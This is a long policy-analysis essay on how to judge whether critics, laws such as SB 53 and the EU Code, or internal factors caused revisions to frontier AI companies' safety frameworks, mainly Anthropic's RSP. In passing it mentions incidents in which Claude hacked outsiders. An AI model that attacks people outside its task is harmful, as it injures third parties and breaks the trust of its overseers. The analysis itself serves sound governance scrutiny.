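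The plausible delay between a critique and a change also depends on the size of the change. Anthropic published the clarifications it credited to readers in version 3.1, five weeks after version 3.0. The rewrite that produced version 3.0 took about a year.

Critics who raised an objection privately before they published it can easily prove the earlier date themselves, by keeping the email and publishing it.

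### The year before RSP 3.0

On February 24, 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause if it could not put the required protections in place. In version 3.0 of its safety document, it introduced a roadmap of public safety goals and regular reports on risk. On the same day, the Pentagon gave Anthropic an ultimatum about its usage policy, which sets out what customers may do with Claude. Anthropic said the ultimatum and the changes to its safety document were unrelated.

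The best evidence for this comes from *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post that Holden Karnofsky (2026) published on the day of the release. Karnofsky worked with METR in 2023 to develop the idea of such policies. He began advising Anthropic about a year after it adopted its own, joined full time in January 2025, and led the work on version 3.0. He writes that he first pushed for the change in February 2025.

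If that date is right, the plan was a year old when the ultimatum came. Anthropic also released its first roadmap and risk report with the new policy, and an outside review of the risk report was already under way. Nobody could have produced all this in a day. The pressure may have begun before the public ultimatum, since disputes with a government department can build for weeks. But a company that wanted to satisfy the Pentagon would have loosened the usage policy, which was what the Pentagon had complained about. The ultimatum might still have affected Anthropic's choice of release date, though there is no public evidence that it did.

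Karnofsky's date also limits what outside critics could have done. A critic who claims to have put the rewrite on the agenda must have made the case by February 2025, but critics had roughly another year to influence its contents because the plan kept developing. For example, Anthropic describes a May 2025 report on its safeguards, written three months after Karnofsky began his campaign, as the prototype for its new risk reports.

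Anthropic published versions 2.1 and 2.2 during the same year, while Karnofsky was already trying to replace the policy. A clause in version 2.2 may have been due for removal before any critic read it. Someone who attacked the clause that summer and then found it gone from version 3.0 could easily take its removal for a response.

Karnofsky also mentions "getting private feedback on previews" of the new policy, including many questions about how different audiences would take the announcement. He does not name the people who gave it or say how many worked outside the company. Any of them might have prompted a change to a clause in January without leaving a public trace. A blogger who raised the same point in March would then have been repeating an objection Anthropic had already considered.

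Anthropic had also noticed some weaknesses on its own. Version 3.0 requires outside review of risk reports only once models reach a very high level of capability. Karnofsky conceded on the day of the release that this threshold would ideally be lower, blamed a lack of time, and suggested that version 3.1 might refine it. If Anthropic lowers the threshold, critics who asked for this after February 24 might deserve credit for prompting it to act, but the company already had the idea.

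Karnofsky was an adviser in late 2024 and an employee a few months later. If an adviser counts as an outsider, the same argument from him against the old policy could have been an outside critique in December and internal disagreement in February.

### The reasons that staff gave

In its announcement, Anthropic gave three reasons for the rewrite. The first was that tests were less conclusive than it had hoped. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing did not prove that the risk was high. Anthropic had expected that crossing a threshold would give it evidence to persuade governments and other companies to act, and an ambiguous result could not do that. The second reason was an "anti-regulatory political climate". The third was that the strictest safeguards would be very hard for a single company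 to achieve, and Anthropic quoted RAND's judgement that one level of security is "currently not possible".

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, gave TIME a shorter explanation. He said it didn't make sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead." This wording comes from Semafor, which quoted him without naming him.

Karnofsky agrees that a company should not promise to stop alone, but he says the revision was mainly about fixing design flaws. The old policy set out AI Safety Levels (ASLs), each a set of safeguards for models of a certain capability. Staff had found the goals of ASL-3 demanding but mostly achievable, and those goals had pushed the company to make its models much harder to misuse for biological weapons. ASL-4 was generally understood to require protecting the models from state-backed hackers. Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable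 chance of needing ASL-4 within two years, and Karnofsky saw no way to meet it in that time without something like a pause, perhaps for years.

According to him, this had bad effects well before the deadline. Teams could try long shots that would probably waste effort, or make small improvements and hope the requirement would not apply soon. Anyone assessing a model also knew that the company could be forced to stop if they found that the model had crossed the line. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that the models lacked the relevant capabilities, though he doesn't think Anthropic made unreasonable calls.

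The accounts differ most clearly on politics. Anthropic lists the political climate as one of its three reasons. Karnofsky says that the poor prospects for regulation were already known and did not prompt the revision. In a comment under Karnofsky's post, Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, gave nearly the opposite account. He said that the old approach depended on governments turning such policies into regulation, that this had become extremely unlikely, and that Anthropic was therefore now relying on transparency.

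These accounts conflict less if they explain different things. The political climate may explain why Anthropic gave up a promise it had once hoped governments would extend to everyone, but it doesn't explain well why this happened in February 2026 rather than a year earlier. Karnofsky's account of the approaching ASL-4 requirements explains the timing better. He adds that waiting until the last moment would have looked worse than making the change on principle.

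Staff may also have supported the revision for different reasons. Karnofsky writes in a footnote that people give different accounts of what changed because they had understood the purpose of the original policy differently. When a chief executive, a board and a drafting team all have to agree, the decision may not depend on any single reason.

Staff don't credit an outside critic in any of these accounts, but that is only weak evidence that critics had no influence. The direction of the change is stronger evidence, because the public critics mostly wanted firmer commitments and the main change loosened them.

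### What the critics disputed

Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, thanked Karnofsky for his candour but disputed his account of the history. In comments on the post, he wrote that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy did bind the company. When he had asked about other promises, they had pointed to the RSP as the explicit commitment he should hold them to. He conceded that Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise the policy, but said that staff had dismissed people who predicted it would use that right.

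Hubinger was one of those employees. He replied that he had only been describing the conditions for a pause under the policy as it then stood, and that whether Anthropic might later rewrite the policy was a separate matter. Habryka disagreed, arguing that a company that can change a commitment whenever it likes has not committed to much. Karnofsky disputed that Anthropic can revise the policy at any time, given how long and hard the process had been. Habryka and Karnofsky both seem partly right, because a year of internal argument does make a policy harder to change, but outsiders can't see or enforce that obstacle.

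Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, wanted a commitment to keep the physical ability to pause, and Karnofsky's reasons don't really answer him. Karnofsky argues against promising a pause in advance because nobody can specify the right circumstances for one, but a company that believes this has more reason to keep the ability to pause.

Habryka says that for years he told Anthropic staff and others that no company working at normal speed could protect its models from state-backed hackers, and that Anthropic would change its ASL-4 security requirements before it had to meet them. Anthropic then dropped the requirements, giving as one reason that it could not meet them alone. Habryka is an unusual candidate for credit because his critique came early enough that it could have influenced the decision, it reached employees, and its argument matches one of the official reasons.

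This is still poor evidence that Habryka caused the change. By his own account, nearly everyone he spoke to at Anthropic dismissed the argument. Karnofsky, who pushed the change through, says that when he first promoted these policies in 2023, he already doubted such security was achievable on a short timescale. Habryka claims only that he was right, and he and the company may both have been responding to the difficulty of keeping out a determined government.

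### How much weight to give a witness

Staff know things that outsiders don't, but they also have reasons to shade what they say. The table lists the main things to check.

| What to check | More weight | Less weight |
|---|---|---|
| Closeness | The witness drafted or approved the clause | The witness heard about it from colleagues |
| Date | The witness gave the reason before anyone disputed it | The witness first gave the reason in reply to criticism |
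| Interest | The witness gains nothing if people believe the reason | The reason flatters the witness or the company |
| Statement against interest | The witness admits something damaging that nobody had proved | The witness concedes only what everyone already knew |
| Corroboration | A dated document or a separate witness agrees | The other witnesses worked on the same announcement |
| Capacity | A person explains their own motives, or a company explains its own commitments | A spokesperson explains what individual colleagues were thinking |
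| Confidentiality | The witness is free to speak, or can say what they are leaving out | An agreement limits what the witness may say, and nobody outside knows its terms |

Karnofsky was very close to the decision. He also stated that the views were his own, which probably let him contradict the company's emphasis on politics. An official post is more authoritative about what Anthropic now promises, but its explanation of the reasons is usually a compromise between several people's views.

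He does much worse on interest, because he was defending a policy that he had led and for which he says he takes significant responsibility. Some of his admissions are damaging. He writes that Anthropic is to blame for the impression that its promise to pause was binding, and that people assessing its models worked under pressure to reach the convenient answer. But the admission about pressure is also his main argument for the new policy, so it deserves somewhat less trust than an admission that didn't help his case.

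Karnofsky says he never expected companies to pause alone, and a report he wrote earlier, when he had no revision to defend, supports him. In that report, which commenters found, he suggested that a company might stop following its "if-then" commitments if a rival who ignored them was close to building more capable models. Other developers have since put competitor clauses into their frameworks. The report also supports a commenter who replied that Karnofsky had nonetheless changed his mind about whether writing down such commitments was a good idea, which he more or less admits.

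His own word is the only public evidence for the starting date of February 2025. He had little reason to invent it, since admitting to a year of lobbying for a weaker promise was unlikely to please his readers. An early draft or a dated memo would be stronger evidence. His post and the official announcement agree, but that adds less support than it may seem to, because he led the work the announcement describes.

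### The promise about non-disparagement agreements

An earlier critique was about confidentiality terms themselves. In May 2024, journalists revealed that OpenAI had asked departing staff to sign agreements never to criticise the company, and to keep them secret, or risk losing equity they had already earned. Around the end of June, Habryka wrote on LessWrong that he knew from private information that Anthropic had also used secret non-disparagement agreements, though he knew of no threat to anyone's equity.

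Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, answered him on the forum within days. He wrote that such terms had been standard in Anthropic's severance agreements, that this conflicted with the company's mission, and that Anthropic had been removing them since June 1. He added that anyone who had signed such an agreement was free to say so.

In RSP 2.0, published that October, Anthropic promised not to impose non-disparagement obligations that could discourage people from publicly raising safety concerns. It also said that no non-disparagement clause would stop anyone from disclosing that the clause existed. Version 1.0 did not include these commitments.

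The order of events is consistent with Habryka's influence, and so is the content, since he had complained about both the agreements and the secrecy. But the OpenAI scandal had also involved both, so the content is little evidence for one cause over the other. If McCandlish's date is right, Anthropic began to clean up its contracts two weeks after the news about OpenAI and about a month before Habryka's post. That date is convenient for the company, because it suggests that nobody had to pressure it. Copies of the standard severance agreement from May, June and July would settle when the changes began.

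Removing a term from contracts is also different from promising in a safety framework not to use it again. Anthropic made that promise only after a co-founder had publicly defended the company on this subject. Habryka's post could therefore plausibly have contributed to the new commitment, but it is unlikely to have caused the change in the contracts.

The episode also shows why silence can be weak evidence. Before July 2024, the lack of complaints from former Anthropic employees about non-disparagement agreements was little reason to think there were none. The people who could have complained had signed agreements that seemed to forbid it, so their silence was about equally likely whether or not such agreements existed.

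### An article that the company changed

In 2023, Anthropic promised to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. In May 2025, it released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections. Obsolete reported that the company had not publicly defined ASL-4 and had quietly abandoned the promise.

Anthropic's spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was "outdated" and pointed to the October 2024 revision, which had changed how the levels worked. After publication, the company told Obsolete that its current policy defined the capability thresholds for ASL-4. Obsolete added this reply and clarified that, although Anthropic's web page of past versions did not explicitly flag the change, a marked-up document linked from that page discussed it.

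The article could not have caused the change it described, because Anthropic had made that change seven months earlier. The only influence we can document in this case is the company's influence on its critic. Obsolete kept its main claim with some reason, since the 2023 promise had covered both the capability thresholds and the tests that would give early warning of them, and the current policy contained only the thresholds.

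Anthropic also defended itself differently in its two replies. Calling the old policy outdated accepts that the promise had gone, but saying that the thresholds exist suggests that the company had kept at least part of it. When official explanations shift like this, it is worth recording which came first and what the company had been asked.

Obsolete said that it had updated its article, but not every critic discloses changes. Anyone comparing a critique with a later safety document needs the version the company read. Otherwise they may credit the critic with a point that the company supplied. The Internet Archive is as useful for finding earlier versions of critiques as it is for finding earlier versions of policies.

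### A promise to revise, made in advance

Companies usually explain a revision when they publish it. By then they know how people reacted to the old text and can choose the most flattering reason. In October 2026, Anthropic explained a revision before publishing it. The sequence is unusually well documented, although the text was a draft federal law proposing rules for the whole industry, not a safety document containing Anthropic's own promises.

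*Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that on October 16 Politico published the confidential draft Anthropic had been circulating among lawmakers. Under the draft, the Commerce Department could block a model only by persuading a federal court, and only if the model posed an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The draft would also have overridden some state laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting.

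Critics compared the draft bill unfavourably with the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in July. Shakeel Hashim, writing for Transformer, objected that the draft set no standards for evaluators and made models much harder to block. Nathan Calvin said it made him "viscerally angry". Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI was less critical. In *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, thezvi quotes him calling it a "pretty reasonable AI safety bill", though Bullock thought a new bill should by then have gone further than FRONTIER.

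Anthropic responded on October 18, according to the Russian-language report *Anthropic перепишет часть законопроекта об ИИ после критики со стороны специалистов* (2026). Anthony Cimino, who leads the company's work with the federal government, listed four main criticisms and answered each. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (thezvi) quotes his statement at length. Cimino promised to revise the wording on state law but was vaguer on the other points, saying, for instance, that it was "probably time to re-evaluate" the harm thresholds.

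This is strong evidence that the criticism led Anthropic to reopen the text. Cimino spoke for the company, and he named the objections two days after the leak, before there was any new wording to justify. His answers also matched the safety advocates' complaints. He promised nothing to David Sacks, the former White House adviser on AI, who had attacked the draft from the other side for covering too many companies.

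Cimino's explanation deserves more caution because it is convenient for the company. He said that the revision would make the wording "better match the intentions" of the policy framework that Anthropic had published in June. On this account, the critics had found a drafting error and the company's aims had not changed. There is some support for this in *Anthropic urges US to not block state AI regulations* (Sunil, 2026), which reported in June that Anthropic had asked Congress not to block state laws unless it passed a rigorous federal one. But that position allows a federal law to override state laws if it is strict enough, and thezvi's complaint was that this draft was not strict enough.

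No revised bill followed quickly. On November 5, the law firm Baker Botts was still describing an early, private draft that would override some state laws, in *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). On November 30, Dario Amodei published an essay with five principles for legislation. The table compares the essay with the draft, using InfoCom's account in *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026).

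| Subject | Leaked draft | Cimino, October 18 | Amodei, November 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| State laws | Overrides some of them | Will revise the wording | Federal law sets a minimum, and states may go further |
| Evaluators | Register with the government, without licensing standards | Proposals to come soon | Government agencies or licensed third parties carry out mandatory tests |
| Blocking a model | Only through a court, after a high burden of proof | Open to discussion | Possible if capabilities pass set limits and safeguards have not kept up |

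Amodei's principles met two of the critics' main objections, and on state law he went further than Cimino had promised. This doesn't prove that the backlash caused the changes, because the politics had also shifted in those six weeks. The Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the November elections, and Stanton's *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (2026) presents the essay against that background. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) describes a plan that Representative Lori Trahan, one of FRONTIER's two sponsors, released on November 19 to let stricter state laws survive her own bill. Regardless of what bloggers had said in October, a company that wanted to stay relevant in the new Congress had good reason to accept a federal minimum by the end of November.

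Some of the ideas are also older than the leak. Cimino said that Amodei's earlier essay on pacing AI development contained proposals too new for the draft bill, and that Anthropic would explore ways for the government to adjust the pace. The principle that links blocking to safeguards probably comes from that essay.

The evidence that the critics had an effect is therefore good up to October 18 and weaker after it. They very likely caused Anthropic to promise new wording on state law. They may well have contributed to Amodei's November position, but the election and Trahan's plan could have led him to it without them. Offices that had seen the draft before the leak may also have objected in private, in which case part of the credit belongs to people who haven't been named.

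### An admission without a revision

The argument over the bill also led to the exchange between Calvin and Amodei. Three of Calvin's nine complaints concerned recent statements or proposals: a letter to Congress that played down incidents in which Claude had hacked outsiders, a remark that "you can't do safety from second place", and the leaked bill. In the reply that thezvi reproduces, Amodei agreed that "some of the examples you cite were mistakes by Anthropic". thezvi takes him to mean these three.

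This statement proves that Amodei had read the critique, and it is about as strong as public testimony gets. He runs the company, he was answering a named critic, and he made the admission around the time Anthropic filed to go public, when most executives would avoid the word "mistakes".

Amodei's apparent regret about three things does not prove that the critique changed anything. Anthropic had walked back the letter before Calvin's list, as Calvin noted there, and Cimino had already promised to revise the bill. The remark about second place was not part of any document, so there was no text to correct.

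Calvin's complaints about RSP 3.0 and the compliance framework did concern safety documents. Amodei conceded nothing on either and defended both as necessary for flexibility. Someone who read only that he had admitted mistakes might expect a stricter RSP to follow, but he had told Calvin that he disagreed about the RSP.

His refusal could still become useful evidence if Anthropic restores a firmer commitment in a later version. The exchange would show that its chief executive knew of Calvin's objection in October 2026 and was not persuaded by it then. Calvin would need to explain what later changed Amodei's mind, which might be a new law or another incident.

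## Government commitments and laws as rival explanations

A new law is one of the easier rival explanations to examine, because its text and dates are public. An investigator can compare the law with a revised framework clause by clause and see which changes the law doesn't explain. The same method works for promises that companies have made to governments. But critics sometimes help shape these laws and promises, so a change made to comply with one may still have started with a critique.

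### The promises made in Seoul

On May 21, 2024, at a summit in Seoul, the British and South Korean governments announced that 16 companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI and China's Zhipu.ai among the signatories. MLex (2025) reported that Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.ai joined in February 2025.

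The commitments are voluntary. Each company promised to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks by the next summit, held in France in February 2025. The text, archived in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), has eight clauses. In the first four, the companies promised to assess risks throughout a model's life, set thresholds at which a risk would be intolerable, explain how they would keep risks within those thresholds, and "in the extreme" not develop or deploy a model if they could not. The other four cover continued investment in these methods, internal responsibilities, public transparency and the role of outsiders. The clause on outsiders is weak, because a company only has to explain how, "if at all", it involves them. The companies also promised to publish their reasons if their approach changed.

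Three of the signatories already had frameworks. Anthropic and OpenAI had published theirs in 2023, and Google DeepMind published its first version four days before the announcement, perhaps with the summit in mind. The Seoul promises can't explain why Anthropic and OpenAI adopted frameworks, but they could explain later revisions.

The other nine frameworks came afterwards. By Zhu's dates, Naver published in June 2024 and Magic in July. Meta, G42, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and Cohere all published between February 3 and February 11, 2025, and Nvidia followed on February 17. Critics are unlikely to have separately persuaded six companies in the same nine days, so the deadline explains the timing much better. Magic is an exception, since it published seven months before it signed.

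Zhu found frameworks from only twelve of the twenty signatories, and none from IBM or Samsung. The promise explains much of the bunching of publications in February 2025, but it can't explain why some companies kept it and others did not. Pressure from critics is one possible reason.

### A clause-level test

For a revision of an existing framework, the deadline says less, and the investigator has to compare the texts. The test has four steps:

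1. List what the law or promise requires, one duty at a time.
2. Check which of these duties the old framework already met. For the rest, write down the change the company would need to make.
3. Compare this list with the actual changes, including any that go beyond the duty or against it, and note any expected change that never appeared.
4. Ask what could explain the changes that remain.

The second step is easy to skip, but it matters because a duty the old framework already met gave the company no reason to change anything, however well that duty seems to match the new text. It also helps to list the duties before reading the revision, because many legal duties are vague enough to fit almost any edit.

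Anthropic's RSP 2.0 is a useful case because it came out in October 2024, five months after Seoul. The table compares some of the changes in Anthropic's changelog with the nearest Seoul promise. It does the same for one change that Zhu found Anthropic had not announced.

| Change in RSP 2.0 | Nearest Seoul promise | Would the promise lead us to expect it? |
|---|---|---|
| Full assessments due after six months instead of three | Assess risks throughout a model's life | No, the promise sets no interval |
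| New threshold for models that speed up AI research | Set thresholds for intolerable risk | Partly, but the promise does not mention AI research |
| Interim safeguards allowed where version 1.0 called for a pause | Stop if risks cannot stay within the thresholds | No, this is closer to the old text |
| More duties for the Responsible Scaling Officer | Assign roles and responsibilities | Partly, but the officer already existed |
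| Outside experts comment on assessments | Consider independent evaluations "as appropriate" | Partly, but the promise leaves the form open |
| Public page with overviews of past assessments | Be transparent about implementation | Yes |

The Seoul commitments fit the new governance and transparency measures best, but they don't explain the looser clauses. Anthropic says it lengthened the interval between tests to avoid rushed work, after its latest round finished three days late. Anthropic could argue that the interim safeguards were compatible with the Seoul commitments, since they had to give the same level of assurance as the standard ones, but the commitments didn't require them.

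A critic who had asked for the new research threshold or for outside experts would still have a claim worth investigating. The Seoul commitments may have encouraged Anthropic to add something on both subjects, but they did not determine what it added.

Google DeepMind published version 2.0 of its framework on February 4, 2025, during the rush before the summit. It had already kept the promise to publish a framework, so the summit better explains when this revision came out than what it contained.

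### The EU Code and California's SB 53

Two laws followed, and Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) explain how each relies on frameworks in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. The European Union's AI Act places duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic" risks. A company can show that it complies by signing a Code of Practice, which requires it to give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets certain criteria. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, requires large developers to publish a framework and also covers models they use only internally. A developer that violates its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation, but it remains unclear what counts as a violation.

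Anyone applying the clause-level test to these rules can start from METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a model document written as if by an imaginary developer. METR marks which passages come from the Code or the AI Act, which from SB 53, and which from neither. It warns that the example may not fully comply with either set of rules, so the investigator should still check the legal texts. The example always covers four risks: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; and harmful manipulation.

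Anthropic responded to SB 53 by publishing its Frontier Compliance Framework on December 19, 2025, less than two weeks before the law took effect. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) calls Anthropic the first major AI company to detail its plans for complying. Anthropic said the new document would be its framework for SB 53 and other regulations, while the RSP would remain a voluntary policy that could go beyond the rules or differ from them.

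If Anthropic kept to this division, the laws should mostly have affected the compliance framework, and the evidence is consistent with that. In March 2026, Anthropic added risk tiers for harmful manipulation to the compliance framework, which then covered the same four risks as METR's example. The RSP still has no threshold for manipulation or cyber offence.

The next table applies the test to RSP 3.0, which Anthropic published in February 2026, eight weeks after SB 53 took effect. The table uses METR's example as a guide to the Code.

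| Change in RSP 3.0 | Nearest legal duty | Would the duty lead us to expect it? |
|---|---|---|
| No promise to pause regardless of competitors | Proceed only if the risk is acceptable (Code) | No, this is closer to the old text |
| Regular risk reports that can include internal models | Report on models (Code); cover internal use (SB 53) | Partly, but Anthropic chose the form and the schedule |
| Outside review of some risk reports | Give independent evaluators access to models (Code) | Partly, but reviewing a report is a different task |
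| Public roadmap of safety goals | No close match | No |
| Security-audit commitments moved to the compliance framework | Publish a framework (SB 53) | Partly, since the law explains why a second document existed |

The laws don't explain the main change, the loss of the promise to pause, very well. They may have contributed to the risk reports, although Anthropic also had its own prototype for these from May 2025. A critic who had asked for regular public reports could not rule out the laws as an explanation for them, but the laws would not show whether the critique also had an effect.

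When Anthropic introduced the compliance framework, it praised SB 53 for ensuring that companies couldn't quietly abandon their commitments. Two months later, it released RSP 3.0 without announcing many of the changes. But those changes were in the voluntary policy, which Anthropic had separated from the document it uses to comply with SB 53.

### When a law leads to a weaker promise

The clause-level test can miss a law's influence, because companies sometimes respond to a law by making changes it does not require. Microsoft had promised to discuss improvements to its framework every six months. In February 2026 it changed this to at least every twelve months, explaining in its changelog that this was "to align with regulatory obligations". According to Zhu, the EU Code requires signatories to assess their frameworks at least every twelve months. Microsoft's old promise already met that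 duty, so the test would predict no change, but the law seems to have influenced Microsoft by giving it a lower standard to adopt.

A campaigner who had asked Microsoft to align its framework with the law could perhaps claim some credit for this edit, but would probably not want it.

The fines in SB 53 could have a similar effect. A firm promise is more expensive to break once a regulator can enforce it, so a company's lawyers have a reason to prefer vague wording or to keep ambitious promises in a separate voluntary document. This is only a prediction, but it means that if a promise becomes vaguer after a law takes effect, the law may still have contributed to the change.

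xAI provides two examples, neither with any published explanation. On December 30, 2025, two days before SB 53 took effect, it replaced its "Risk Management Framework" with a "Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework", which is close to the law's own term. The date and the title together are good evidence that xAI was preparing for the law. Zhu counts nine material changes in that revision, and only one was a weakening.

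Six months later, xAI dropped its promise not to deploy a system that was dishonest at least half the time on a test called MASK. Under the new version, xAI instead judges whether each identified systemic risk, and the overall systemic risk, is acceptable. The EU Code is the more likely source for both this wording and a very similar sentence in METR's example, because METR drew its example mainly from the Code. A text-matching program might still flag xAI's sentence as copied from METR.

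Even if a company copied METR's example, this would not show that it had followed METR's advice. METR released the text for anyone to use, and wrote that it does not represent what METR would recommend if there were no regulation. The company would have used METR's wording to comply with the law.

### Critiques that work through a law

A law can also be the means by which a critique changes a company's document. A critic who fails to persuade the company may persuade a government, which then requires the company to do what the critic wanted. In that case, proving that the company acted because of the law does not refute the claim that the critique led to the revision.

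The Seoul commitments may be a case of this. METR had helped develop the idea of scaling policies in 2023, and under the Seoul clauses companies similarly set thresholds for dangerous capabilities and stop if their safeguards are not good enough. In the UK government's press release, METR's founder Beth Barnes welcomed the agreement on "red lines", and OpenAI's Anna Makanju said the commitments would promote practices like the Preparedness Framework. These statements show that both organisations approved of the result, but not that either wrote any part of it.

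The similarity between METR's writing and later frameworks is also hard to interpret, because METR and the companies borrowed from each other. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a survey of what frameworks contain, opened one edition with the Seoul clauses. A company whose framework resembles that survey may have taken the shared wording from the Seoul commitments rather than from METR.

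Better evidence would be a dated submission from METR to one of the two governments, with drafts of the commitments from before and after it arrived. An official who helped draft the commitments could also explain where a clause came from. An investigator would also need evidence that a company changed its framework because of that clause.

California has a clearer public record. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an earlier bill, SB 1047, and then convened a working group to propose a policy for frontier models. Anthropic (2025), which endorsed SB 53, described the group's members as academics and industry experts. Legislatures also publish successive versions of a bill, so a critic can compare the text before and after a recommendation. Companies rarely publish their drafts, so influence on a law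 can be easier to prove than direct influence on a company.

The companies shape these laws too. Anthropic described SB 53 as formalising practices that responsible developers already followed. If that is right, METR's early work with Anthropic might have influenced the RSP, which might have influenced the law, which might have led another company to revise its framework. Each step is plausible, but the whole chain is less likely than any single step.

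SB 53 also requires developers to describe how they incorporate "industry-consensus best practices" into their frameworks. If a critic's proposal becomes an accepted practice, companies may have a legal reason to address it, even if no legislator considered it.

### How to avoid counting the same influence twice

Suppose a law requires a clause that a critic had also wanted, and a company adds it. There are at least four explanations:

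- The critic persuaded the company directly.
- The critic helped to bring about the law, and the law led to the clause.
- The law led to the clause, and the critic had no effect on the law.
- Neither the critic nor the law made a difference.

The first two can both be true, in which case their combination needs a place on the list.

If the company says that it added the clause to comply with the law, its statement supports the second and third explanations equally. An investigator can't count the same statement again as evidence that the critic influenced the law. That evidence has to come from the legislative record.

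A campaign group can also count the same effect twice. It might tell donors that it influenced a law and five company frameworks. If the companies changed their frameworks only because of the law, those changes are consequences of the group's influence on the law, not separate achievements.

Some invented numbers show how much credit passes through a law. Suppose a critic raised the chance that a law would pass from 40% to 50%, and a company had a 90% chance of adding the clause with the law and a 20% chance without it. If the critic affected the company only through the law, the chance of the clause was

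with the critic: 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.55

without the critic: 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.48

The critic made the clause 7 percentage points more likely, while the law made it 70 points more likely. The 7-point increase may still be a good result for the critic, because a law applies to many companies at once. But the changes at those companies are not independent successes, since most depend on whether the law passes.

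An investigator can separate direct influence from influence through a law by looking for changes that the law did not require. A company might have acted before the law was likely to pass, gone beyond what it requires, or not been subject to it at all. For example, Anthropic published a marked-up text for RSP 2.2, which took effect in May 2025, and has done so for most revisions since. SB 53 became law later that year, and it requires a justification for changes but not a marked-up text. If a critic had asked Anthropic for marked-up versions, the law would be a weak rival explanation.

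### Whether the required explanations help

Both sets of rules require developers to explain revisions. Under SB 53, a large developer that makes a "material modification" to its framework, a term the law does not define, must publish the new version and a justification within thirty days. Under the EU Code, a signatory must give each update to the AI Office within five business days, with a changelog that states how and why the framework changed. The public may not see the changelog unless the company also publishes it.

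These duties should lead developers to state more reasons for their changes, which investigators can then test. Anthropic's compliance framework is an early example of what investigators might get. In it, Anthropic promises a changelog with justifications within thirty days of a material update. Zhu reproduces the changelog entries.

| Version | Date | Main change | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
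| 1.1 | March 2, 2026 | Revised risk tiers for all four risks | To "better align with our evolving threat models and capability assessments" |
| 1.2 | June 8, 2026 | Revised thresholds for automated research and for novel chemical and biological weapons | To reflect the threats better and clarify how the research threshold works |
| 2 | July 24, 2026 | Revised the automated-research threshold again | To match RSP 3.4 |

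The reasons given for versions 1.1 and 1.2 describe Anthropic's goals, but not what prompted the changes. Its threat models might have evolved because of an experiment, an incident or a critic's argument, and the stated reasons would be true in each case. Such an explanation might well satisfy the law, but it does little to show what caused a change.

The reason for version 2 is more useful because it leads to another document. In the changelog for RSP 3.4, published sixteen days earlier, Anthropic says it revised the threshold because of "further issues that have come up in discussion". One issue was whether a model would cross the threshold if AI progress were steady or slowing, but still much faster than it would have been without AI tools. Anthropic decided it would not. An investigator could look for this specific issue in critics' earlier writing, although Anthropic does not say who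 took part in the discussion.

The voluntary policy changed first and the legal document followed, so the law doesn't explain the new threshold, even though the threshold appears in a compliance document. If a critic did prompt the change in the RSP, the matching edit to the compliance framework followed from that change and is part of the same success.

Zhu checked whether developers had become more open about their revisions after SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026. On the strict reading, 60% of material changes were silent in the three revisions before that date (92 of 153), and 67% in the five revisions after it (160 of 239). Zhu rightly draws no causal conclusion from this. Even if every change were independent, the margin of error on this seven-point difference would be about ten percentage points either way. The two groups also contain different companies, with Meta, Microsoft and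 Naver only in the later one and OpenAI only in the earlier one. Of the two companies in both groups, the silent share rose at Anthropic and fell at Google DeepMind.

The later group also leaves out four Anthropic revisions from 2026 that came with marked-up text. Zhu counts these as having no silent changes, so including them would lower the 67%, though nobody has counted the material changes in three of the four. There was also no strong reason to expect SB 53 to reduce the rate, because a company can justify a revision in general terms without listing what it changed. The comparison gives no sign that the law made revisions easier to follow, but it is too weak to show that the law failed to.

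New York's RAISE Act, another state law on frontier AI, does not take effect until January 1, 2027, but some companies may have revised their frameworks in 2026 to prepare for it, as xAI seems to have done for California's law. For a revision late in 2026, an investigator should therefore add the act's duties, including any duty to explain changes, to the list in the first step of the test.

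## The companies' own research, incidents and competition as rival explanations

The text of a law is public, so an investigator can compare it with a revised framework, but most of the evidence for the other common rival explanations stays inside the company. A developer may revise a safety document because its staff learned something from testing, because a model did something alarming, or because of what competitors did or might do. Each of these tends to leave evidence that a critique alone would not.

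| Rival explanation | Trace that a critique alone would not leave |
|---|---|
| Internal research | The change fixes a problem that only staff could see, and earlier test records show the problem |
| Incident | The change deals with how the failure happened, including details the company had kept private |
| Competition | The change follows or anticipates a rival's release, and makes it easier to keep up |
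| Imitation | The change resembles a rival's earlier text or practice in ways that no critic had proposed |

### Anthropic's review of its first year

When Anthropic released version 2.0 of the RSP in October 2024, it also published a short review of how well it had followed version 1.0. In it, Anthropic admitted four shortfalls, all of which it thought posed minimal risk.

| Shortfall | Response |
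|---|---|
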